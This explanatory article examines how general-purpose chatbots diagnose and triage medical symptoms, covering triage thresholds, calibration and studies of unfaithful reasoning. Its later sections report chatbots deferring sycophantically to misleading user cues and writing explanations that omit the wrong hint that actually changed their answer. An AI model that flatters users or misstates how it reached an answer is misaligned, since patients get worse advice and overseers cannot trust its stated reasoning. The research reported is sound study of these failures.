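# Medical triage by general-purpose chatbots: confident diagnoses and explanations without evidence

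## What counts as support for a diagnosis, and what does triage need?

A general-purpose language model is a computer program trained on a large and varied body of text to answer questions of any kind. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot all run on such models. People bring them medical problems, although their makers did not build them as medical devices and regulators have not approved them as such. When someone types a few symptoms in ordinary words, the chatbot often replies with a probable cause, reasons for that diagnosis, and advice on whether to wait, book an appointment or go to hospital.

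In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, up from the 230 million it reported that January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. Both totals include people who want help with a lab result, a coming appointment or an exercise routine, so they overstate how many ask about symptoms. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026 by purpose. Nearly one in five dealt with a particular person's symptoms, test results or conditions, and in one in seven of those the person was someone other than the user, such as a child or a parent. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 15,555 health conversations that ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated.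 Questions about symptoms and test results made up 15 to 18% of them, depending on the country. The true shares are probably higher, because someone worried about their own chest pain may ask what causes chest pain in general, and a classifier will file that under general information.

Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. A quarter said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% said they use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. The polling organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults now turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. About one in five of those who had used AI this way gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Closed clinics may be another reason. By OpenAI's own count, in *AI as a Healthcare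 Ally* (2026), seven in ten US health conversations take place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm, but so does most of the week. Costa-Gomes and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that personal questions about symptoms make up a larger share of health conversations in the evening and at night than in the morning. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI for health advice. Many had consulted it before they had any diagnosis, to get an initial sense of the problem, judge how serious it was and look after themselves in the meantime.

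OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, letting a small group of early users connect medical records and wellness apps in a separate space within ChatGPT. The company described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", wording that matters because a product's intended use is relevant under medical-device law. On 23 July OpenAI began rolling out a revised version to US users aged 18 and over, on the web and iOS, on free and paid plans. With the user's permission, this version can draw on connected records in any conversation. OpenAI said it made the change because early users had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space. Safeguards confined to that space would have missed most of those conversations.

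Symptom checkers, such as those of WebMD, the Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service, existed before language models. They typically followed fixed rules. The user picked symptoms and answered set questions, and the program returned possible conditions and advice on urgency. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, date the first systematic test to 2015, when researchers ran 45 short written patient cases (vignettes) through these tools. The review *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* lists 23 symptom checkers in that test. Since then, some have come close to medical professionals and others have done worse than chance, according to Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*.

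### Four questions about one answer

A critic who calls a chatbot's diagnosis unsupported may mean any of four things. The diagnosis may be wrong. It may go beyond what the patient reported, because the same symptoms fit other conditions equally well. The medical claims may have no reliable source. Or the reasons in the answer may have little to do with how the model reached the diagnosis.

Each complaint needs its own check. To check correctness, a reviewer compares the answer with what the illness turned out to be or, in a test, with a reference answer that clinicians have agreed on. To check fit with the patient's facts, the reviewer goes through the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and looks for anything in the patient's account that favours one condition over the rest. To check source support, the reviewer confirms that the cited document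 exists and contains the claim. The last property, which researchers call faithfulness, is the hardest to check because a false account of the model's reasoning can read as well as a true one. To test it, the reviewer has to change the input and see what happens to the output.

In an invented case, a 52-year-old smoker writes that his chest has felt tight since he carried boxes upstairs this morning, and that the tightness is easing now that he has sat down. The chatbot tells him that he has most likely strained a chest muscle, because he was lifting. It advises him to rest and to see a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week, and it links to a hospital's page on muscle strain. He goes to the emergency department anyway, where his heart tests come back clear and the doctor finds a strained muscle.

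The diagnosis was right, but the facts he gave did not support it. Tightness that comes on with effort and eases with rest is a common sign of a narrowed heart artery. In a smoker of 52 it is a red flag, a symptom that signals possible danger and calls for prompt assessment. Pain when he pressed on the spot would have pointed towards the muscle, but the chatbot never asked about it. The hospital page is real and accurate, but if it doesn't explain how to tell a strain from a heart problem, it supports the advice to rest a strained muscle and not the claim that he has one. To test whether the chatbot based its diagnosis on the lifting, as it said, someone could delete the boxes from his message and ask again. If it still answered "strained muscle", the lifting probably did not determine the diagnosis.

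Another chatbot might have told the same man, without citing anything, that the trouble could well be his heart and that he should go to hospital at once. That answer would have been wrong about the organ but still better, because it followed from what he had written.

A chatbot can diagnose correctly and still recommend unsuitable medicines. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers posed as patients with diseases common in poorer countries. ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials, although its diagnosis was correct in 16 of those 23. Citations can be a separate source of error. *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* reports that 52 of 540 Copilot answers about dietary supplements attributed a claim to a page that did not contain it.

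An answer can be right without a citation, and a doctor on the telephone seldom cites anything. But without a source, the patient has no way to check the claim, and this matters more with a chatbot because its fluency says little about its reliability. Even a perfect citation can't establish a diagnosis by itself. A guideline can establish that heart disease causes chest tightness in smokers, but whether a particular smoker has heart disease depends on facts about him.

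### From the likeliest diagnosis to the safest action

The man with the tight chest has to decide now whether to stay at home, even though he doesn't yet know what his condition is. Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where, before anyone has settled the diagnosis. The recommended action is called the disposition. Kopka and colleagues gave the models they tested three dispositions to choose from: call an ambulance or go straight to the emergency room, try to see a doctor (within the next week, for example), or let the problem get better on its own and check it again in a few days. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means recommending more. Both happen, and a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies has drawn particular attention to under-triage.

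Kopka and Feufel consider advice on urgency arguably the most useful thing such a tool can give a layperson. This makes sense because different diagnoses often call for the same action. A heart attack, a blood clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta are different diseases, but a patient at home should do the same thing about all of them. Whether he has a strained muscle or acid reflux may interest him, but it makes little difference to whether he should go to hospital.

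Diagnosis and triage also use probabilities differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the man's account leaves a 60% chance of muscle strain, 20% of reflux and 15% of other harmless causes. The remaining 5% is split between a heart attack or a threatened one (3%), a clot in the lung (1.5%) and a torn aorta (0.5%). Muscle strain is the most likely diagnosis, but the triage decision depends on whether a 5% total chance of a dangerous cause is too high.

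How much is too much depends on what each mistake costs. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975, for decisions about treatment, and as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* points out, it also applies to decisions such as referring a patient to a higher level of care. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, set out the derivation, which is short. A patient either has an emergency or does not, and either goes to hospital or stays at home, which makes four possible outcomes, each with a cost. "Cost" here covers harm to health as well as money and time. Only two differences between these costs matter:

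- C_under is the extra cost of staying at home, compared with going, for someone who has an emergency.
- C_over is the extra cost of going, compared with staying at home, for someone who does not.

Let p be the probability of an emergency. Advice to stay at home then carries an expected cost of p × C_under from missed emergencies. Advice to go carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over from unneeded visits. Going is the better advice when

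p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over.

Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C_over + C_under) > C_over, and so

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as an unneeded visit, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The man's 5% risk is well above that. If an unneeded visit counts as one unit of harm, staying at home has an expected harm of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units, and going has an expected harm of 0.95 units. The chatbot could truthfully tell him that his pain is most likely harmless, since there is a 95% chance that it is, but advising him to wait a week would still be unsafe. Doctors reason this way without doing the calculation. Malaria can kill quickly, and *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses it as an example of a disease that clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable.

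The ratio of 50 is only an illustration, but it is close to what some doctors accept. About 300 Dutch family doctors answered a survey on chest pain, *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, and they generally wanted no more than 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals. A later paper by the same research group, *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, gives the limit as 50 for each case of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a threatened one). One true case in 51 referrals is again about 2%. The match is loose because the doctors' limit is an average over all the patients they refer, while the threshold is the lowest probability at which a patient is still worth referring.

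People can reasonably disagree about the ratio. At 10 to 1 the threshold rises to 9%, and the man should not go to the emergency department; at 100 to 1 it falls to 1%. When nobody can put numbers on the harms, Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability p and asking whether missing an emergency would be at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as a wasted trip. At 5%, that is 19 times. For a possible heart attack most people would probably say yes, but a wasted trip is worse for some patients than for others. An uninsured patient may face a large bill, and someone in a remote area may face hours of travel. Needless alarm does more harm to these patients, who also have more reason than most to ask a chatbot first. A tool that avoided under-triage by sending every user to the emergency department would be useless.

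Further questions can change the disposition. In the framework that Nixon and colleagues use, each finding multiplies the odds of a condition by a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the finding counts for or against it. The man's odds of an emergency start at 1 to 19, or 5%, which is above the threshold. Suppose, using invented ratios, that pain on pressing the spot has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 and pain spreading down the arm has a ratio of 3. If he reports only the first, the odds fall to 0.3 to 19, or about 1.6%, just under the threshold. If he reports only the second, the probability rises to about 14%. The chatbot in the example asked about neither.

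The formula simplifies real triage, which has more than two dispositions. A same-day appointment or a call to a nurse may catch many emergencies at a fraction of the cost of a hospital visit, so a patient just below the threshold for the emergency department may still need to speak to someone today. The formula also requires a probability, and chatbots tend to answer in words. "Most likely a muscle strain" could fairly describe a case with a 1% chance of an emergency or one with a 20% chance. With a threshold near 2%, only the patient with the 20% chance should go to hospital immediately.

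## Why does a model give one confident answer from a few symptoms?

When the man with the tight chest reads "most likely a muscle strain", he may imagine that the chatbot looked up his symptoms somewhere. It may have looked up nothing. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chatbot's software passes his message to the model along with the company's standing instructions, and the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, in which each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it:

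P(w1, w2, …, wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × … × P(wn | w1, …, wn−1).

These probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. Much of that text concerns medicine, where chest pain after lifting often appears with a pulled muscle. Many such patterns are medically sound, so the answer is often right, but the model can write a diagnosis and reasons for it from the patterns alone. Some chatbots also fetch documents for the model to draw on (retrieval), but the model still composes the reply token by token.

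Naming one condition also discards information. Suppose the model's probabilities matched the medical ones in the invented case, with 60% on muscle strain and 5% on the dangerous causes together. If the software always picks the most probable continuation of "The most likely cause is", it will write "a muscle strain" every time, and the sentence won't mention the 5% chance of something dangerous. The rest of the answer depends on that choice. An explanation of a muscle strain will probably mention the boxes, because such explanations usually mention lifting, whether or not the boxes influenced the diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis can get an equally smooth explanation. *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes* (2025) tested four chatbots on ten exam-style cases and found that several wrote persuasive explanations for incorrect diagnoses.

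A model can also list several possible causes, or ask whether it hurts to press on the spot. How often it does either depends largely on its training after pretraining.

### What training rewards

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident falsehoods to both stages of training. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. The proof uses the language model as a test of whether statements are true. A statement passes if the model gives it a probability above some cutoff. Roughly, the model's error rate when it generates text is at least twice the test's error rate on an even mix of true and false statements. The test works well where the text has a pattern, as spelling does, but badly on arbitrary facts such as strangers' birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only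 once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Thousands of pages repeat that heart disease causes chest pain, so the argument predicts that models will make few errors about that and more about details that appear in a single case report. But no training text records whether this man's chest hurts when he presses on it, so a model can only ask him or guess.

Guessing pays under the usual scoring. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, which is always at least as good as zero. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave partial credit. Deducting L points for each error would change the incentive. Answering would then be worthwhile only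 when

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L).

The threshold for answering has the same form as the triage threshold, but it uses the penalty for a wrong answer instead of the burden of an unneeded visit. If the penalty is 9 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, it should always answer.

A follow-up paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests how accuracy scoring affects a more cautious model's score. The researchers gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the cautious version, a model answered each question twice and declined to answer if it found that its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut correct answers from 71% to 61%, and the published scores imply that it cut wrong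 answers from 28% to 9%. Many users would welcome that trade, but a ranking by accuracy would put the cautious version lower. In another run, the researchers told the models how they would score errors. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the double check, which is worse than they would have scored by answering "I don't know" every time.

The questions were trivia. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring penalizes caution, but it doesn't measure how much of any chatbot's overconfidence comes from such scoring. Most of the authors worked at OpenAI, which chooses what to train its own models for and doesn't have to wait for public tests to change. In a summary of the research on its website, OpenAI rejects the idea that such errors are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

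Developers also commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters compare answers and developers train the model towards the ones the raters prefer. If the raters like fluent, definite and agreeable answers, the training will favour those qualities even when the answers are inaccurate. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) describes sycophancy, or agreement with the user's stated views, as one possible result, because treating the user as right makes an answer look more helpful.

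In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on conversations with replies rewritten to sound warmer. The models' error rate on questions from medical licensing exams rose by 8.6 percentage points. Across four kinds of test, the average rise was 7.4 points, and it reached 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Three of the models also went through the same training with cold, concise replies, and their accuracy mostly held steady or improved, so retraining alone probably didn't cause the errors. The models are now old, and they learned warmth by imitating examples rather than from users' ratings. The experiment therefore shows that a warmer manner can reduce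 accuracy, but not by how much in a current chatbot.

A misleading suggestion from the user can make a chatbot's diagnoses much less accurate. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) tested five chatbots on diagnoses of the mouth and jaw, collecting 200 answers from each chatbot for each wording of the prompt. Gemini was right 65% of the time with a neutral prompt, 53% with a misleading cue and 32.5% with an authoritative one. The figures for ChatGPT were 57.5%, 43.5% and 28.5%. A patient who writes "it's probably just a pulled muscle" gives the chatbot a cue similar to the milder of the two.

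### Answering from half a history

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette unfolds in steps, with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Every model worked through every vignette three times, and medical students marked the answers against the manual's key. The study became known for two numbers that measure different things, a failure rate above 80% at the start of a case and a success rate above 90% at the end.

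The first number is the share of differential-diagnosis questions that a model did not answer completely correctly. The questions ask for every option that applies, so a model failed if it picked all the right conditions and one wrong one. Rao and colleagues report that this rate often exceeded 80%, and the news service 2 Minute Medicine reports that it exceeded 80% for all 21 models. The second number comes from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work, which announced that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the relevant information.

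The models score much higher with partial credit. A commentary on the website Peter Attia MD puts their accuracy on differential diagnosis at around 75%. An invented example shows how this accuracy is compatible with a high failure rate. If a question has six options and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right only 18% of the time (0.75^6) and fails the other 82%.

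In the statistical analysis by Rao and colleagues, accuracy was about 21 points higher on final-diagnosis questions than on differential-diagnosis questions. They conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. That may be right, but the model also has more information by the time it gets the final-diagnosis question, which usually has only one correct answer. The study did not vary the information while keeping the question the same.

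The researchers also turned off web search and, in models that had it, extended reasoning, so current chatbots with these features might do better. However, the vignettes are public, so some models may have been trained on them, which could have raised their scores. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones from the same company, but differential diagnosis remained the weakest area. It was also ChatGPT's weakest area in *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, a 2023 study by some of the same researchers.

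A vignette includes what its author considered relevant, but patients often don't know what to mention. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, July 2026) argues that safe triage depends on "reasoning from silence", which means recognising that a patient may not have mentioned something because nobody asked. In its example, a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds or that it was the worst of her life, both red flags for a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The chatbot doesn't misread her message, but it doesn't ask about either detail. It suggests tension headache or migraine, mentions a bleed only when prompted, and recommends routine follow-up.

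A tool that treats silence about a symptom as a "no" can underestimate the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bleed causes 5% of headaches like hers, and that 90% of bleeds and 10% of other headaches start suddenly. If a doctor asks about a sudden start and she says no, the odds of a bleed fall from 5:95 by a factor of 0.1/0.9, and the probability drops to about 0.6%. Now suppose nobody asks, and only half of patients with a sudden start would mention it unprompted. The probability that she says nothing about it is 0.55 if she has a bleed and 0.95 if she does not, so her risk is still about 3%. With the earlier threshold of 2%, a tool that treats her silence as a "no" would advise her to stay home, when it should send her to hospital or, better, ask the question.

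According to Sivanathan and colleagues, a clinician with a sparse history considers more conditions, investigates on weaker suspicion, and asks for what is missing. They cite an experiment by Auger and Scott with 1,000 simulated headache consultations, in which models did little of this. When the history was cut to 20% of its full content, the rate at which models identified it as insufficient for a decision rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and their lists of possible conditions did not widen. With full histories, the same class of model identified the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time.

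Sivanathan and colleagues blame the training objectives, since neither predicting probable text nor pleasing users gives extra weight to a rare catastrophe. This explains why models aren't cautious by default, but it doesn't rule out making them cautious through further training.

### When more evidence does not help

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' emergency-department triage improves as they receive more information, as it should if missing information were the whole problem. The researchers used software to turn 425 real patient records into conversations between a nurse and a patient. Six models assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They did this after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, and again after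 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining turns. The researchers measured agreement with the recorded level by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises an error by the square of its size, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing level 1 with level 2.

Given the complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. In the conversations they scored between 0.31 and 0.50, and the later turns didn't help:

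| Model | Complete record | After the main complaint | After the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |

No model clearly improved, and only the two Qwen models declined by more than chance could easily explain. Letting the models write out their reasoning first did not remove the plateau, and it lowered most models' scores.

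Srirag and colleagues attribute the plateau to anchoring, or giving too much weight to an early or prominent piece of information. Deleting the opening turns lowered agreement at the first checkpoint by as much as 0.21, while deleting later turns changed almost nothing. But by the end of the conversation, deleting the opening lowered agreement by only 0.01 to 0.02 for Claude, GPT-5.5 and the larger Gemma, too little to distinguish from chance. The models may have worked out the complaint from later turns, as two of them could when asked. So the experiment gives good evidence that the models gained little from the later information, and weaker evidence that the first complaint held them back throughout.

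The models could find the relevant facts. Claude and GPT-5.5 both identified the same red flags in the later turns, an average of 3.8 in the most urgent cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the typical probability of the correct urgency level fell during the conversation to between a half and a sixth of what it was after the opening turn.

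Three emergency clinicians, who are also co-authors, triaged 50 of the same conversations. Like the models, they could choose when to commit to a triage level. They tended to wait longer than the models and scored between 0.887 and 0.943, while the best model scored 0.295. On another 50 conversations, which were written by clinicians, the models reached 0.48 to 0.63 by the end, so the computer-written dialogues may partly explain their low scores. But the clinicians scored well on the computer-written dialogues, which suggests that these contained the necessary information. The task was also easier than consumer use in one respect, because a nurse asked the questions. A chatbot advising a patient at home has to come up with them itself.

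### Measuring confidence

A confident tone would do less harm if chatbots used it only for answers that were likely to be right. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a chatbot gives 100 diagnoses at 90% confidence and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 points. To score a model overall, researchers usually group its answers by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and calculate the average gap, weighted by group size, which they call the expected calibration error. If the chatbot gives another 100 diagnoses at 60% confidence and 55 are correct, that group's gap is 5 points and the expected calibration error is 12.5 points.

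Even well-calibrated confidence can fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that attached "70%" to every answer and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers would carry the same confidence as its right ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

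Before anyone can calculate either score, they need a number for the model's confidence. They have four main ways to get one:

- **Words.** "Most likely" and "possibly" are what patients usually see, but someone has to translate them. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), on questions about medical images, uses a table that assigns a probability to each term. A different table would give a different calibration error for the same answers.
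- **A stated percentage.** The tester asks the model to add a figure. This works with any chatbot, but the model writes "90%" in the same way as it writes the rest of the reply, and nothing guarantees that the figure reflects a calculation.
- **Token probabilities.** The tester reads off how probable the model made the words of its answer. This requires access that companies often withhold, and it can confuse doubt about the diagnosis with doubt about the wording, since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" compete for the same probability.
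- **Agreement across repeated answers.** The tester asks the same question many times and counts how often the diagnosis recurs. This needs no inside access, but it costs more, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

Token probabilities were once the most promising of these measures. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), another study of medical images, considers stated percentages the most practical measure, but notes that they are poorly calibrated unless developers train models for calibration.

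In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. The models had trouble adjusting their confidence and identifying questions that lacked the information needed for an answer. According to Sivanathan and colleagues' summary, virtually none could flag such a question, and they answered with full confidence instead. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis using the same 1,373 questions, objects that metacognition involves several abilities. A model might give its wrong answers lower confidence and still fail to notice that a question has no answer.

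*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines how a model's confidence changes during a consultation. In an invented example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the chatbot diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98 out of 100. When the patient adds that he has watery diarrhoea, it switches to a urinary infection with a confidence of 95. The paper also compares 27 ways of estimating confidence on 583 cases, revealing the information in six steps from 1% to 100%, and finds that none was dependable. Some methods based on stated confidence did well on two collections of doctor-patient conversations but markedly worse on cases from licensing exams, where methods based on token probabilities and repeated answers did better.

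Ren and colleagues got better results by changing what the score measures. Their method looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed disease and checks which ones the patient has reported, which ones conflict with the patient's account, and which ones nobody has mentioned. Missing information directly lowers the score. In one set of tests, the method's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the other methods.

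Newer models are more accurate, but there is little evidence that they are better calibrated in medicine. The four models that scored below zero under heavy penalties were all leading systems in late 2025. A 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues, cited by Sivanathan and colleagues, tested how models revise a judgement when new clinical facts arrive. Leading models were systematically overconfident and did worse than experienced doctors. They also seldom chose the option saying that a new fact changed nothing. Training aimed at calibration helps. Outside medicine, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that extra training cut the calibration error from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones, with confidence averaged over repeated answers.

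An error of 10 percentage points may be tolerable in a quiz, but it is far too large for a triage threshold near 2%. A model could also be well calibrated about the diagnosis it ranks first but badly wrong about the risk of an emergency. Sivanathan and colleagues therefore want confidence to measure how thoroughly the dangerous alternatives have been ruled out. Checking such a figure takes a lot of data, because among 100 patients whose true risk is 2%, a tester should expect two emergencies but could easily see none or four.

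## Does the explanation show how the model reached its answer?

A patient who can't rely on a chatbot's confidence may look at its reasons instead. The man with the tight chest read that he had probably strained a muscle because he had been lifting boxes. A doctor can judge whether that explanation is medically sound. But it also appears to describe how the chatbot reached its diagnosis, and that description can be false even if the explanation is medically sound.

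An explanation that comes after the diagnosis can't have produced it, because a model writes its text in order. Many models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or with the answer. This reasoning can affect the answer, but it doesn't have to. The model has processed the whole question before it writes the first step, and its internal calculations may already favour one answer so strongly that almost any reasoning will lead to it. In that case, the model will most likely write the reasons that usually accompany that answer, which in medicine are textbook reasons.

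*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds two technical reasons why a model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. A model runs many calculations at once, but a chain of thought is a single line of text that can describe only some of them. A model can also often reach the same answer by several routes, so the text may describe one that the answer didn't need. The paper cites Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Lindsey and colleagues also gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model's derivation included the value 0.8, which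 it had obtained by working backwards from 4.

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. The explanation the man received can be faithful only if the lifting influenced the diagnosis and the explanation leaves out no other important factor. If he had added "it's probably just a pulled muscle" and the chatbot had given that diagnosis because he suggested it, an explanation that mentioned only the boxes would be unfaithful, even if he really had strained a muscle.

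### Influences the explanation leaves out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy across a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations contained arguments for the merits of the chosen option but no mention of the pattern.

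*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Before each question, the models saw three examples whose answer was always B. The examples had almost no effect. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1 or 2% of the time, so this weakness may have faded since 2023.

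A blunter influence still worked. The researchers added a line to each question saying that a certain option was correct, and in one version of the test that option was wrong:

| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Explanations that mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 0% |

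Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint. When the hint was correct, no model mentioned it.

The test doesn't measure how often a patient's own guess would sway a chatbot, because a line that states the correct answer is close to an instruction, and a model may reasonably treat it as coming from someone who knows. The prompt also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room to mention the hint, and the researchers counted mentions with a keyword search that could miss subtle ones. Still, the hint changed 72 of ChatGPT's 100 answers, and the explanations for those 72 gave medical reasons with no sign of what had changed the answer.

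### When "acute" becomes "chronic"

Patients rarely send hints of that kind, but they do report facts that matter, and a faithful explanation should change when those facts change. Xu, Gao and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (August 2026). They ran 14 models on four sets of medical questions (MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the medical part of MMLU) and collected about 364,000 answers, including some to unedited questions and some to non-medical ones. Software edited the medical questions. Some edits reversed the severity of a condition ("mild" became "severe"), negated a finding ("reports" became "does not report"), or changed the patient's age or sex. Others removed a sentence, added an irrelevant one or altered a time.

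One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, with acetazolamide, dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem as the options. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly chose acetazolamide, with the reasoning that it prevents altitude sickness. The software then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different illness, in which people who have lived at high altitude for years make too many red blood cells. The model's new reasoning began by describing mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", then recommended acetazolamide for that. Doctors have also used acetazolamide for the chronic illness, so the answer may be defensible, but the reasoning isn't, because it still addresses the acute illness.

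Xu and colleagues call this pattern decoupling, and their main measure is the Chain-Decoupling Rate, or CDR:

CDR = P(the reasoning does not register the edit, and the answer does not change).

The figure comes from 10,615 edits to severity, negation and demographics, divided equally among 11 of the models. Under a simple rule, the reasoning counted as reflecting an edit if it contained the new wording.

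| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registered the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not register the edit | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

An unchanged answer is usually not a mistake here, so the rate of 72.9% is less damning than it sounds. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither thought the edit had clearly made the original answer wrong. That figure includes questions that at least one clinician found ambiguous; both agreed that the original answer still held for 60.4%. One clinician also judged 27% of the edits invalid. The software gives any patient between 18 and 60 a new age of 5, 12, 75 or 85, so it could easily produce an implausible case, such as a lorry driver aged five.

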